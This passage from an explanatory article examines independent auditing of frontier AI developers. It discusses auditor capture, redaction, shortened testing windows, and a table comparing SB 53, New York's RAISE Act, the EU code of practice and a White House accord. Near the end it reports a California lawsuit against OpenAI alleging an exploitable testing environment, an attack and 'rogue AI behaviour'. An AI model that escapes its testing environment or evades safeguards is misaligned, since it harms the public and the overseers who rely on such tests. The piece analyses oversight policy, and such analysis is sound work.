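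Auditors who work inside a company also form ties with its staff. Chiodo expects auditors who go to Friday staff drinks to find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Companies could rotate the auditors, but each new team would need time to learn how everything works.

Amodei's plan lets Anthropic redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings that are merely unfavorable. A public report shouldn't explain how to break a safeguard, so Chiodo goes too far in thinking that reserving any right to redact gives up too much. But Edwards has a point that companies will decide what to redact for political and commercial reasons. A board committee or regulator that receives the full text can judge whether the company redacted it honestly.

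Developers also control the schedule. SecureBio, which tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra before its release and got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio had to reduce the scope of its work, and it published these facts, as the standard calls for. Readers can then give the result less weight, but disclosure doesn't make up for the lost testing time.

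An auditor who depends on the company for fees, access and time will find it hard to refuse bad terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* devotes an appendix to the risks of "auditee pays" models and the alternatives. One possible alternative is for all developers to pay into a fund that a regulator uses to hire the auditors. In the shop's case, the bank could choose the auditor and send the shop the bill.

### What governments require

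Ziosi and colleagues call California's SB 53 a "trust but verify" approach. The state lets developers design their own safety practices, requires them to publish evidence about them, and gives public bodies some ways to check that evidence. The table compares this law with three other sets of rules for developers of the most capable models.

| Rules | Who checks | What they see | Must anyone test whether safeguards work? | From when |
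|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer; state officials receive reports | A published safety framework, a report on each new model, reports of serious incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use | The framework must describe how the developer assesses safeguards and uses outsiders, but the law requires no outside audit | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer; a new state office receives reports | A published safety framework and reports of serious incidents | Similar to California | 1 January 2027 |
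| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | The developer and, with some exceptions, independent evaluators; the EU's AI Office supervises | A safety framework and detailed reports on models | Yes, including whether someone could get around them | The underlying duties apply from August 2025, and the AI Office can enforce them from August 2026 |
| White House accord | An "independent external auditor or evaluator" | Left to the companies | The auditor assesses safety practices, but the accord sets no test | Signed 29 September 2026 |

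The EU code goes furthest on testing, but companies may choose another way to comply with the AI Act. A developer that has signed the code can also skip independent evaluation if it can't find qualified evaluators, or if its model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU code.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and about whether a developer follows its own framework. This gives companies a reason to be careful about what they claim, but also to write vague frameworks, because a promise to "test regularly" is harder to break than a promise to test every two weeks.

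NPR reported in the autumn that no law required outside evaluations, but Illinois's SB 315, which resembles California's law, provides for independent audits of frontier developers. How much these audits reveal will depend on their criteria and on how much the auditors see. A developer could pass an audit of whether it followed its own framework even if the framework was weak.

Under the 2025 text of California's AB 1405, AI auditors would have to enroll with a state agency from January 2027 before carrying out the audits the bill covers, and the public could report auditors' misconduct. The bill wouldn't require developers to hire an auditor. A register could still have helped in New York City, where employers choose and pay their own auditors.

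The White House accord has six signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and is not legally binding. In it, OpenAI committed to independent assessments of its safety controls, and it cites its four assessments as support for that commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They may well support it, because the accord's wording is so general that a six-week review of selected tests could satisfy it.

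Courts may see more than any of these auditors. On the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that it used a "flawed and exploitable testing environment" to test models it knew were dangerous (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI*, 2026). The suit relies on consumer protection and public nuisance law, and accuses OpenAI of misleading consumers about its efforts to test models safely (Reuters, *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*). Bonta says the attack was one of 80 known incidents.

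No court has ruled on these allegations. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can demand internal messages and question employees under oath, including those OpenAI hasn't approved for interviews. The lawyers will be looking for evidence against the company, so their findings won't be a balanced sample of how its safeguards perform. In Washington, some legislators have proposed a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models, but it hasn't become law.
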